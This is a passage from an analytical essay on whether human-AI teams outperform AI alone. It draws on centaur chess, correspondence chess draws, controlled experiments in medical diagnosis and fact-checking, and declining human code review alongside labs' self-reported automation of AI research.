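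Engines without human partners did better at that 2007 event. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that about half of the entrants let their engines play automatically. One of these, Rybka running on 32 processors, took first place without losing a game. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines playing alone, so they qualified at about the same rate as everyone else. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, played the Rybka entry and couldn't tell whether he was facing an engine or a centaur.

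The organisers lengthened the games in 2006 to give the human partners more time for analysis. After the 2007 qualifier, they considered lengthening them again, partly because many players thought this would improve the humans' chances.

### Regan's two measures

The computer-chess expert Kenneth Regan tried to compare freestyle teams with engines by the quality of their moves. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) covers all eight tournaments in the series that began with Cramton and Stephen's win and ran from 2005 to 2008. Regan took 850 data points from these tournaments, each with at least 100 moves, and compared them with a nearly equal number of performances by computers playing alone in the same years. About half of the computer performances came from international computer tournaments and the rest from CEGT, a project that rates engines by playing them against each other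 in long matches.

Regan then had another engine, Stockfish 4, judge the moves. He calculated the percentage that matched Stockfish's first choice and the average error, meaning how much worse the moves were than Stockfish's preferred moves, by Stockfish's evaluation, in units of roughly one pawn. Players make bigger errors when one side is already ahead, so he also calculated a scaled version of the average error that allowed for this, and he left out positions in which either side led by more than three pawns.

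Freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places on matching, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100, when an even contest would have given them about half. On average error, raw or scaled, they took slightly less than half of the top places.

The two measures can rank players differently because matching reflects only how often a player chooses Stockfish's move, whereas average error also reflects how much worse the other moves are. Suppose a team matches 65 moves in 100 and loses 0.2 of a pawn on each of the other 35, for an average error of 0.07. An engine that matches only 60 but loses 0.15 on each of the other 40 has a lower average error, 0.06. Regan's freestyle teams may have fit this pattern, finding the best move more often but losing more when they missed it.

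That would fit a human partner who usually improved on a single engine by consulting several, but occasionally overruled them badly. There are more mundane explanations, though. A team that compares several engines will tend to play moves on which they agree, and Stockfish is likely to agree too, whether or not this makes the team stronger. The CEGT engines also had two hours for their first 40 moves, considerably more than the freestyle players, and Regan found that the CEGT results kept freestyle from breaking even on errors. Some of that difference may therefore be due to thinking time.

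If Nickel's count for 2007 is typical, a good part of the freestyle results came from engines running unattended rather than from centaurs, which makes it harder to tell what difference, if any, the people made.

Stockfish may also have marked some deep ideas as errors, because it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did. Regan thought it could still measure overall quality, just as a net can compare how many particles are in two bodies of water even if most slip through. An earlier version of his study used Rybka, which could have inflated the scores of the many teams that had used Rybka themselves. Stockfish avoided this problem because it did not yet exist during the tournaments, though its ancestor Glaurung did.

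So the study gives some evidence of complementarity up to 2008, but much weaker evidence than the matching figures alone suggest. The economist Tyler Cowen used the data in his book *Average Is Over* to argue that a person with a computer was stronger than a computer alone, provided the person knew what he was doing. He was less confident soon after the book came out, writing in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) that a turning point might be near. By his account, quoted in Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013), the best human-computer teams had beaten the best programs at 90 minutes a game in about 2008, but perhaps no longer did. People still helped when they had a day for each move, but had not helped for some time in games lasting a minute or less.

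avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, reposted a harsher verdict by the writer Gwern Branwen. He thought that the centaur era in chess had lasted barely a decade, and a year at best in the board game Go, after which the human became "a net liability". He blamed Cowen and Kasparov for encouraging complacency about jobs. A commenter objected that nobody should generalise from board games, in which the options are limited and both players see everything, to all human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had made that generalisation first, when it suited them. He also noted that the centaur tournaments had stopped, so the date when people stopped helping in games of normal length is largely a guess.

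### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) still runs tournaments and allows players to use engines. Hans Berliner won its fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with two wins, one of which he attributed to a clerical error.

Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, described how he used to beat opponents who had engines of their own. Against Carlos Cruzado Duenas he reached a position that a well-known opening book had analysed. The book gave only one move, castling, and engines rated it highly because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the extra pawn was useless, because in the resulting endgame each side had a queen and a bishop, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours, and Black could hold the draw indefinitely by blocking White's advance on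 the dark squares. He moved a rook instead, which led to a winning endgame with rooks in place of queens. The engines of the time could not search far enough ahead to find the win.

In 2017 Edwards beat the Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov, with a new 12th move he had prepared before the game. The move set up a bishop sacrifice four moves later, so an engine that searched only a few moves ahead would show White losing a piece. Edwards called the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". The former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position a month later and played a different move.

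Both wins came from research, like Stephen's 16th move in 2005. Edwards knew which of an engine's evaluations to doubt, and he had months to test his doubts with the engine's help. The database that ChessBase advertised in *Talking modern correspondence chess* was based on the same idea, that opening research was a joint effort between player and engine.

By Edwards's account, new engines that judge positions with neural networks ended this within a couple of years. His one remaining hope was very long manoeuvring in positions with fixed pawns, and he tried it in the championship final against Sergey Osipov. He planned to force one of Black's pawns forward to a square where it would leave Black's position open to attack. By move 71 he had forced the pawn part of the way. He believed he could force it further, but this would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player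 can claim a draw after 50 such moves. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. He may have found something that the engines could not find, but he never tested the plan by carrying it out.

The next final, played from November 2022 to August 2025, had no real wins. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, called the outcome "perhaps paradoxical". Of the 136 games, 126 were drawn, and the other ten counted as wins because one of the players, the former world champion A. S. Dronov, died while they were in progress. His ten opponents in those games shared the title. The remaining six players also drew every game, and presumably missed the title only because they had finished their games with Dronov before he died.

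The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because the federation couldn't find 17 who had qualified and were willing to play. By late August 2026 they had finished 54% of their games, "unfortunately all in draws!", as Tani (2026) wrote in the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The federation has put off the 35th final until 2027 and is again unsure of finding 17 players. People are still keen to play at lower levels, and entries for the championship's preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. As with baseball's umpires, correspondence chess with engines survives partly because people like it.

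Officials and players have been trying to bring back decisive results. In August 2025 the ICCF announced, in Bokar's *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration* (2025), an unrated trial tournament whose games start from unbalanced positions. One side begins with an advantage and tries to win, while the other tries to draw. The positions came from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition for engines alone. Tansel Turgut, who shared the 33rd title, was one of the two people who proposed the trial. In Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), a participant in an event of this kind looked forward to a tournament in which "99% of the games will not be draws".

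Another trial began that November with 13 strong players and 78 games. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, explained that about 98% of games in many tournaments were now drawn, too many for the usual tiebreaks to separate the players. The retired physicist Venceslav Rutar devised the new scoring system. A win earns five points. In a draw, the player with more material left gets three points and the other gets one, or each gets two if material is level. Readers objected that the side with less material sometimes has the better position, and that players would stop making sacrifices. Tani's report of August 2026 mentions neither trial, and both undecided world championship finals use the ordinary game.

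### What the draws can show

All these draws could mean that the human players contribute nothing, since people who were better than others at working with engines should win a game now and then. They could also mean that both sides now play too well for anyone to lose. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, so a player can make small mistakes without losing. Once everyone's mistakes are small enough, every game is drawn, even if some players still make fewer mistakes than others.

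Edwards found some evidence for this second explanation when he checked his old games with modern engines. Almost all the games contained serious errors, so players used to win because their opponents blundered. Engines also have trouble beating each other. TCEC starts its games from unbalanced positions to avoid too many draws, even though the leading engines have kept getting stronger. If a stronger engine often can't beat a weaker one from the normal starting position, then a stronger centaur probably can't either, and we can infer little from the lack of wins about who is stronger.

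The draws would be weak evidence about hybrids in any case, because every player in an ICCF final may use engines. If all 17 people improved on their engines by the same amount, they would still mostly draw with each other. A test of whether people add anything would have to include engines playing without human help. Edwards's description of how his research stopped helping him is better evidence that people now add little, though it is one man's experience and he chose the examples.

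Unbalanced openings could help, but only if the organisers choose the right degree of imbalance. If a position is completely winning, every competent team will win with the better side and lose with the worse one, so the match will be tied. The useful positions are close to the border between a win and a draw, where a little extra skill changes the result. A good test would have a skilled player with an engine face the same engine running alone on identical hardware, with each playing both sides of many such positions.

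The reason people no longer improve an engine's play matters little for results in ordinary chess, but a great deal for predictions about other work. One possible reason is that the engine alone already draws with everyone, so a human partner can't improve the score. Battery design and software development have no such limit on useful improvement, so hybrids could last much longer there. Another possible reason is that engines judge positions better than people in every respect, in which case people could become useless in any work where machines improve enough.

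### Copying the engine or buying a faster one

People paired with an engine don't always copy its move when they should, as with the hotel reviews, and the better engines get, the harder it is to tell when they are wrong. The person can therefore do harm, although supporters of centaurs argue that he can't, because he can always copy the engine's move. Engines now play at about 3600 Elo, according to Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. In the comments below that piece, he cites an expert's estimate that the world champion, given unlimited time, could hope for one draw in ten games against an engine. In fast games, even a person who copies perfectly loses time reading the move and entering it.

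Another objection to the copying argument applies even to a player who never makes a bad correction. The argument compares a team with the same engine on the same computer, but the money spent on the person could have bought a faster computer. If an engine on hardware costing m scores A(m), and the same engine with a human partner scores T(m), copying guarantees that T(m) is at least A(m). But if the person costs w, a buyer gets a higher score from the team only when T(m) is greater than A(m + w), which copying does not guarantee.

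A 2014 blog post on computer chess, *the new chess world champion*, provides a basis for roughly pricing a human partner's help. Doubling an engine's speed used to add about 50 Elo points, but by 2014 the estimate was closer to 30. A 30-point lead means scoring about 54% against the slower version. If doubling the speed of a $2,000 computer costs another $2,000, a partner who adds 30 points is worth at most $2,000 over the life of the computer, which would be a small salary. But the next doubling costs $4,000, and the one after that $8,000. A team that already owns a very fast machine might therefore find a good human partner cheaper than another 30 points of speed, provided the faster engine can't already find what the person would contribute.

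At the top of correspondence chess, neither a more powerful computer nor human supervision seems to improve results. Edwards says that most of his rivals can afford powerful desktop computers, and they draw with one another anyway. The cheapest adequate arrangement would be an ordinary, unsupervised computer, as one would also expect in the AI period of Kulveit and Hadshar's scheme.

In the freestyle tournaments, it can be hard to say what counts as playing without a human. Sujay Jagannathan, who ran the 32-processor Rybka entry in 2007, had used similarly powerful hardware in the previous event and come second to last in the final. He told Nickel that better opening preparation, fewer bugs and some luck made the difference. The engine chose its moves alone, but a person had prepared it. Cramton and Stephen also did much of their work before the game. Much of the human contribution seems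 to have moved from playing to preparation before it became unimportant, and counting entries as "engine-only" leaves out that preparation.

### A program that chooses between engines

Cowen was ready to concede that the age of human-machine cooperation in chess was over, after seeing the results of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had taught itself to play. But in Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), he suggested how humans might become useful again. Other companies would build programs like AlphaZero, the programs would sometimes disagree, and a person could look into the disagreements and decide between them. Cramton and Stephen had done something similar with Shredder and Fritz.

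*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a team of AlphaZero players that DeepMind trained to play in different styles. All the players share one neural network, which receives an extra input that specifies which player it plays as. In training, most of them earn a reward for winning and another for putting their pieces on different squares from the most similar teammate. This second reward falls to zero once they are different enough and turns negative if they drift too far apart, so that they don't play badly just to be different. One player is rewarded only for winning.

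The players came to prefer different pawn structures and openings. The best of them was 30 Elo points stronger than the ordinary AlphaZero. When the program chose a player according to the opening, the team was 50 points stronger than AlphaZero, enough to score about 57% against it. By 2024, Cowen had written in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* that the human in a centaur had usually chosen between programs when they disagreed, and that a program now did this.

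Zahavy and colleagues compared their team with AlphaZero playing alone, not with a person choosing among the same players. So they showed that a program can choose well enough to help, but not that it chooses better than a person would. They also calculated how many chess puzzles the team would solve if someone always picked a player who had the right answer. Nobody can do this in a real game without already knowing the answer, but it gives an upper limit on what any human or machine chooser could achieve.

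The puzzles were positions that engines handle poorly, including some by the mathematician Roger Penrose. People can solve most such puzzles, although they are much weaker than engines overall. They still understand a few things about chess that engines miss, but Zahavy and colleagues note that these positions are becoming rarer. A centaur would benefit only if such a position came up in a game and the person recognised it.

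## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

In a controlled experiment, unlike in most chess tournaments, researchers can give the same tasks to people alone, to the machine alone, and to people using the machine. For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers, of which 74 reported scores for all three in enough detail. Those 74 papers covered 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

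### Average results in two large reviews

The experimenters had measured performance in many different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Augmentation was common, and on average people with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of the people without it. But there was no complementarity on average, because the teams did worse than whichever partner was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

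Results differed considerably by type of task. In about 85% of the comparisons, people chose from a fixed set of options, and the teams fell 0.27 short of the better partner. When people created open-ended work such as a text or an image, the teams came out 0.19 ahead. That lead could be chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between deciding and creating probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which the AI can take over. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say.

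Which partner was stronger mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI raised their results by 0.46. When the AI was better, the teams scored 0.54 below the AI alone, even though its advice helped people more than usual. If a task followed the same pattern over time, a team would benefit from an improving AI until the AI overtook the person, and after that the person would hold the team back. This is only a guess, because the review compared different tasks and didn't follow any of them as the AI improved.

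Most of these experiments used AI that classified or predicted things, and ChatGPT had been public for only about seven months when the search period ended. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They found 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The estimated shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks were different, so we can't conclude that teams have got worse.

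Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new review tested the AI alone. The other 397 can't show whether the people were needed, though they may show that AI helps people. Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents do nearly all of the searching, reading and extracting of numbers. A model from another company rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no mistakes. The researchers also checked small samples themselves, but they acknowledge that different models can make the same errors. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the AI systems in this review are probably out of date too.

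### Doctors with language models

Medical diagnosis is a useful test because researchers have run similar trials with successive models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in late 2023 in which 50 American doctors spent an hour on up to six cases based on real patients. Nobody had published the cases, so a model could not have learned the answers in training. Half the doctors could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

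The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues thought prompt wording might explain why GPT-4 did better alone, because they had refined their prompts over several attempts, while the doctors had no training. Of the 50 doctors, 29 had never used the chatbot or used it less than once a month.

The same model did help with some medical reasoning. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, but took about two minutes longer per case.

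Later diagnosis trials have mostly found that language models help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, those with a model named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing advice from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones, although some of the gain may have come from seeing the same cases twice.

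Two of the newer trials also scored the model alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the cases and marking scheme from 2023 with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on up to ten difficult cases each and collected 556 answers. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the three the doctor listed.

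| Trial | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% or 90% | 47–83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The last column divides the doctors' gain by the gap between the scores of doctors alone and AI alone, so anything over 100% would be complementarity. The range for the trial by Everett and colleagues is wide because the paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in its summary and 87% in its results. In the newer trials, a language model did help doctors diagnose, contrary to the earlier finding. Doctors with the model still scored lower than the model alone, although in the trial by Everett and colleagues the difference was small enough to be due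 to chance.

"AI alone" is also a slightly misleading label, because clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up, which somebody still has to do on a ward. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models beat clinicians in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced. A hybrid in which a person collects the facts and a model interprets them could therefore last longer than these scores suggest, but only until machines could collect the facts as well.

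### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A team can do worse than the person would alone if the person accepts the machine's wrong advice (over-reliance), and worse than the machine would alone if the person rejects its correct advice (under-reliance). People could avoid both mistakes if they knew when the machine was better than they were, but they often don't know this.

The kidney specialists lost nearly all of their missed points by rejecting correct advice. They gave their own diagnoses first and then saw GPT-5's suggestions. In 178 cases, the first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, but the doctors corrected themselves in only 85 of these. Bad advice spoiled just one of their 69 correct first answers. Bentegeac and colleagues call this a "failure of uptake" and cite interviews in which doctors described checking a model's output against what they already knew. That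 habit protects doctors from a bad model's errors, but it also means they miss much of the benefit of a good model. The first answers in this group were also correct only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. Doctors who expected advice may have tried less hard, or the groups may have differed by chance.

Radiologists made the opposite mistake in an experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with scans, and most of the radiologists also got advice from GPT-4. Some saw a single diagnosis, some a ranked list of five, and some a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong answer 63 to 80% of the time. With the other two formats,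 they repeated the AI's mistakes only 25 to 31% of the time. Some would have made the same mistake without help, so these figures overstate how often they followed the AI.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured both mistakes under nine kinds of help. They work at Google DeepMind, where people check the output of AI models, and wanted to find out how to help those people do it better. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Nine groups of workers saw different parts of this, and a tenth saw none. The results below come from the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was lowest.

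Workers without help were right 71.3% of the time on the sentences that the AI had judged correctly. Workers who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time on these sentences, but they did significantly worse than workers without help when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Workers who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3% when the AI was right and did no worse than workers without help when it was wrong. This was the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It seems to have worked because workers could use the AI's findings without seeing its verdict.

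Another group saw two arguments from the AI, one for each verdict. They did about as well as people with no help, whether the AI was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the long text.

### Fact-checkers who outgrew their assistant

Jain and colleagues then tried a division of labour that didn't require anyone to judge when to trust the AI. They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and people decided the other sentences by majority vote.

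Over the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the workers' majority vote 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences that the AI was unsure about, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Those sentences were 14.6% of the set, so letting people decide them added about 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8) and brought accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%. This is one of the few good examples of complementarity in which the AI was the stronger partner. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used for scoring, which probably makes the gain look a little larger than it would be on new sentences.

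A later wave drew on the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Individual workers without help were now right 82.7% of the time over the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave, though some of that rise could reflect which workers came back. The quotations and search results no longer made a detectable difference. Showing people the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than showing them nothing. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI according to the AI's confidence was still more accurate than either alone, at 90.3%.

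Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" because the best way to combine people and AI depends on how good each is, and both keep changing. Within a few rounds of their study, the people had improved so much that the assistant no longer helped them. Practice may explain part of the earlier 91.3%, since workers from previous rounds also took part in that round.

In the long run, the AI is more likely to change than the people working with it. In the first wave, people contributed because they beat the AI by about 11 points on the sentences it found hard. If the AI had improved by 11 points on those sentences, that advantage would have disappeared, unless other sentences took their place. Jain and colleagues expect something like this if nobody intervenes. They call a future in which AI alone consistently outperforms human-AI teams "the default trajectory".

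### Better design and training

A common explanation for these disappointing scores is that experimenters combined people and machines carelessly, and Vaccaro and colleagues agree. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in their first review gave each partner its own part of the job in advance. Those three showed a small gain over the better partner, but it was too uncertain to be strong evidence. In their second review, teams did better when people and AI divided the work, whether compared with people alone or with the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experiments with a division of labour may differ in other ways too, so the result is worth testing in future experiments but doesn't yet prove that dividing the work helps.

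In medicine, the best evidence for the reply comes from comparing the two trials that used the same six cases. In the 2023 trial, doctors got a chatbot and no instructions. In the other, by Everett and colleagues, someone showed doctors how to paste in the whole case, which removed most of the difficulty of writing prompts. A customised GPT-4 then made its own diagnosis, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and commented on both. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%. GPT-4 alone did about as well as it had in 2023, so the doctors probably improved because of the new procedure and their greater experience with chatbots.

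This evidence has two weaknesses. The 75% for doctors without AI comes from the first answers of the group that later consulted it, so some of that group's improvement may have come from taking a second look. The AI also tended to drift towards the doctor's opinion, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. This makes its second opinion less useful, because it is more likely to repeat the doctor's mistakes.

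Better explanations may help as well. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, while the bare diagnosis and the ranked list brought no clear gain. GPT-4 was itself slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, but the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The result agrees with the second large review, in which explanations were associated with larger gains for people, but not with the first, in which they made no difference. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people accept more advice without making them better at spotting wrong advice.

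The evidence on training is mixed. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a poorer country in which doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. Because all of these doctors had taken the course, the comparison doesn't show how much the training helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports another trial in which deliberately wrong advice from a model misled doctors despite their training.

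Design can close much of the gap between a team and a stronger machine, but in these diagnosis trials it hasn't put the team clearly ahead. The fact-checking team did get ahead, by leaving 85% of the sentences to the AI. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI also reduced the human share of the work. Two radiologists normally read every scan, but in the trial AI marked suspicious areas and helped decide whether a scan needed one reader or two. Sánchez reports that among nearly 106,000 women, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. A hybrid might therefore keep improving while people do less of the work.

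### One day's score and the long run

An experiment tests particular people and a particular model at one time. That is often enough for a hospital deciding what to do this year. MASAI, for example, is strong evidence that the new procedure is better than the old one. As Heydari points out, it isn't evidence of complementarity, because nobody tested the AI without radiologists. It also doesn't show whether radiologists will still be worth having when a better model comes out.

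Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, list several limits of a finding of complementarity. Researchers can calculate it only afterwards, when they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to trust on the next patient. It doesn't show whether the advantage will last if the model is updated or people's skills change. It also ignores how large the gain is and how much time and money it took.

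Using AI can also change people's own skills, sometimes for the worse. In one colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. Heydari cites a controlled experiment in which students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better while they had it, but did worse than students who had never used it once it was taken away. A version of the chatbot with guidance from teachers largely avoided this harm. The fact-checkers got better with practice, so the effect probably depends on how much of the work people still do themselves.

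A human-AI team can look more successful when the people in it lose skill. Heydari gives an example in which people's score with AI falls from 90 to 85, while their score without it falls from 80 to 70. The benefit of having AI appears to grow from 10 points to 15, although people are doing worse both with and without it. If the AI alone scores a steady 75, the team's lead over the better partner stays at 10 points, because the better partner is at first the person and later the AI. Comparing the team with the AI alone as well as with the person therefore guards against part of this error, but most experiments on generative AI don't include the AI-alone comparison.

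To find out whether hybrids last, researchers would need to repeat tests of the same kind of work as models improve, with people who have had time to adapt. The two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues come closest, but the tasks changed along with the AI. The two trials on the same six medical cases kept the tasks fixed, but both used versions of the same model, so they show the effect of a better procedure rather than a better model.

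## Programming, research and forecasting with AI

The doctors and fact-checkers in those experiments worked on questions that had a right answer. Programmers and researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking and when an answer is good enough. If hybrids last anywhere because they get better results, it is likely to be in open-ended work like this. AI already does a large and growing part of this work, so it matters whether the human share is shrinking towards zero or levelling off. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies' measurements of their own staff. These companies have the best data, but they also sell the product, so their figures need checking against independent ones.

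### Programmers and the wait for a reviewer

Programmers usually submit changes to a shared program as "pull requests", which a colleague reads before they are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that told them to double their output with AI. They did, and the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. By then AI was writing about 90% of them. The number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many requests to review. These figures come from counts of pull requests, not from developers' impressions of their own productivity.

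The company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review, not by getting reviewers to work faster. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. People reviewed about 211 of those, more than twice the original 89, and about 99 had no human reviewer, nine times the original 11. Someone looking only at the reviewers' workload would have thought the company depended on them more, although they were reviewing a smaller share of its pull requests.

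Reviewers did examine AI's work, leaving about 9% more comments on AI-written requests than on others and taking about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. They accepted both kinds equally often, after allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change, but the acceptance rate doesn't show how well the code worked afterwards. The study is good evidence that human review limited the company's speed and that the company responded by reviewing a smaller share of its code, but much weaker evidence about what the company lost by doing so.

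*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an independent analysis of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, found a similar decline, but only among some programmers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the requests without such traces. That share was the same in early 2024, before programmers had coding agents (AI programs that write and run code over many steps). The share for AI-written requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests it comes from a few very prolific people.

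Among the "fleet operators" in the analysis, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human review of open-source code could settle near its present level if fleets remain unusual, but it will probably keep falling if most programmers start working this way.

Anthropic has run into the same limit. Its report *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Both claims come from the company itself, and the amount of code is a poor measure of progress because AI can easily write more than a job needs.

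### How the laboratories measure their own automation

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale's levels and gives Anthropic's figures for August, all self-reported.

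| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Works fully autonomously, from finding the problem to deploying a solution | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% (under 1% in February) |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
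| AL0 to AL2 | Ranges from nothing to a smaller role than at AL3 | Less than 10% |

The AL4 share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A person still supervises all work at AL4, so the increase does not mean that people's share has fallen to 74%. The AL4 share could reach 100% with people still involved in all of the work. Work without any human involvement would appear at AL5, where Anthropic found none.

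The measurement is also rough. Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI grouped the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents by how long a person would have needed, and used an AI classifier to judge which had succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had involved at least one human intervention.

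A single short correction counts the same in that figure as repeated rescues. People also sometimes step in when they don't need to, although OpenAI concluded that agents still need "significant human steering", especially on complex tasks. Agents completed somewhat less than half of these successful tasks without intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well have been the more open-ended ones, where people matter most.

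The human share of the work also depends on how the work is measured. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, so people accounted for about a quarter of the hours. But an hour an agent spends waiting for a test to finish is hardly equal to an hour a researcher spends choosing the next experiment. OpenAI also reported that high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what its agents write. This is only weak evidence that people do the planning, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out.

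OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks hardest to automate as automation progresses. If so, they could stay fully occupied while doing a narrower range of work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments, but attendance has already fallen as agents have become good at such repairs, and one team has stopped holding them.

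### An outside estimate of the speed-up

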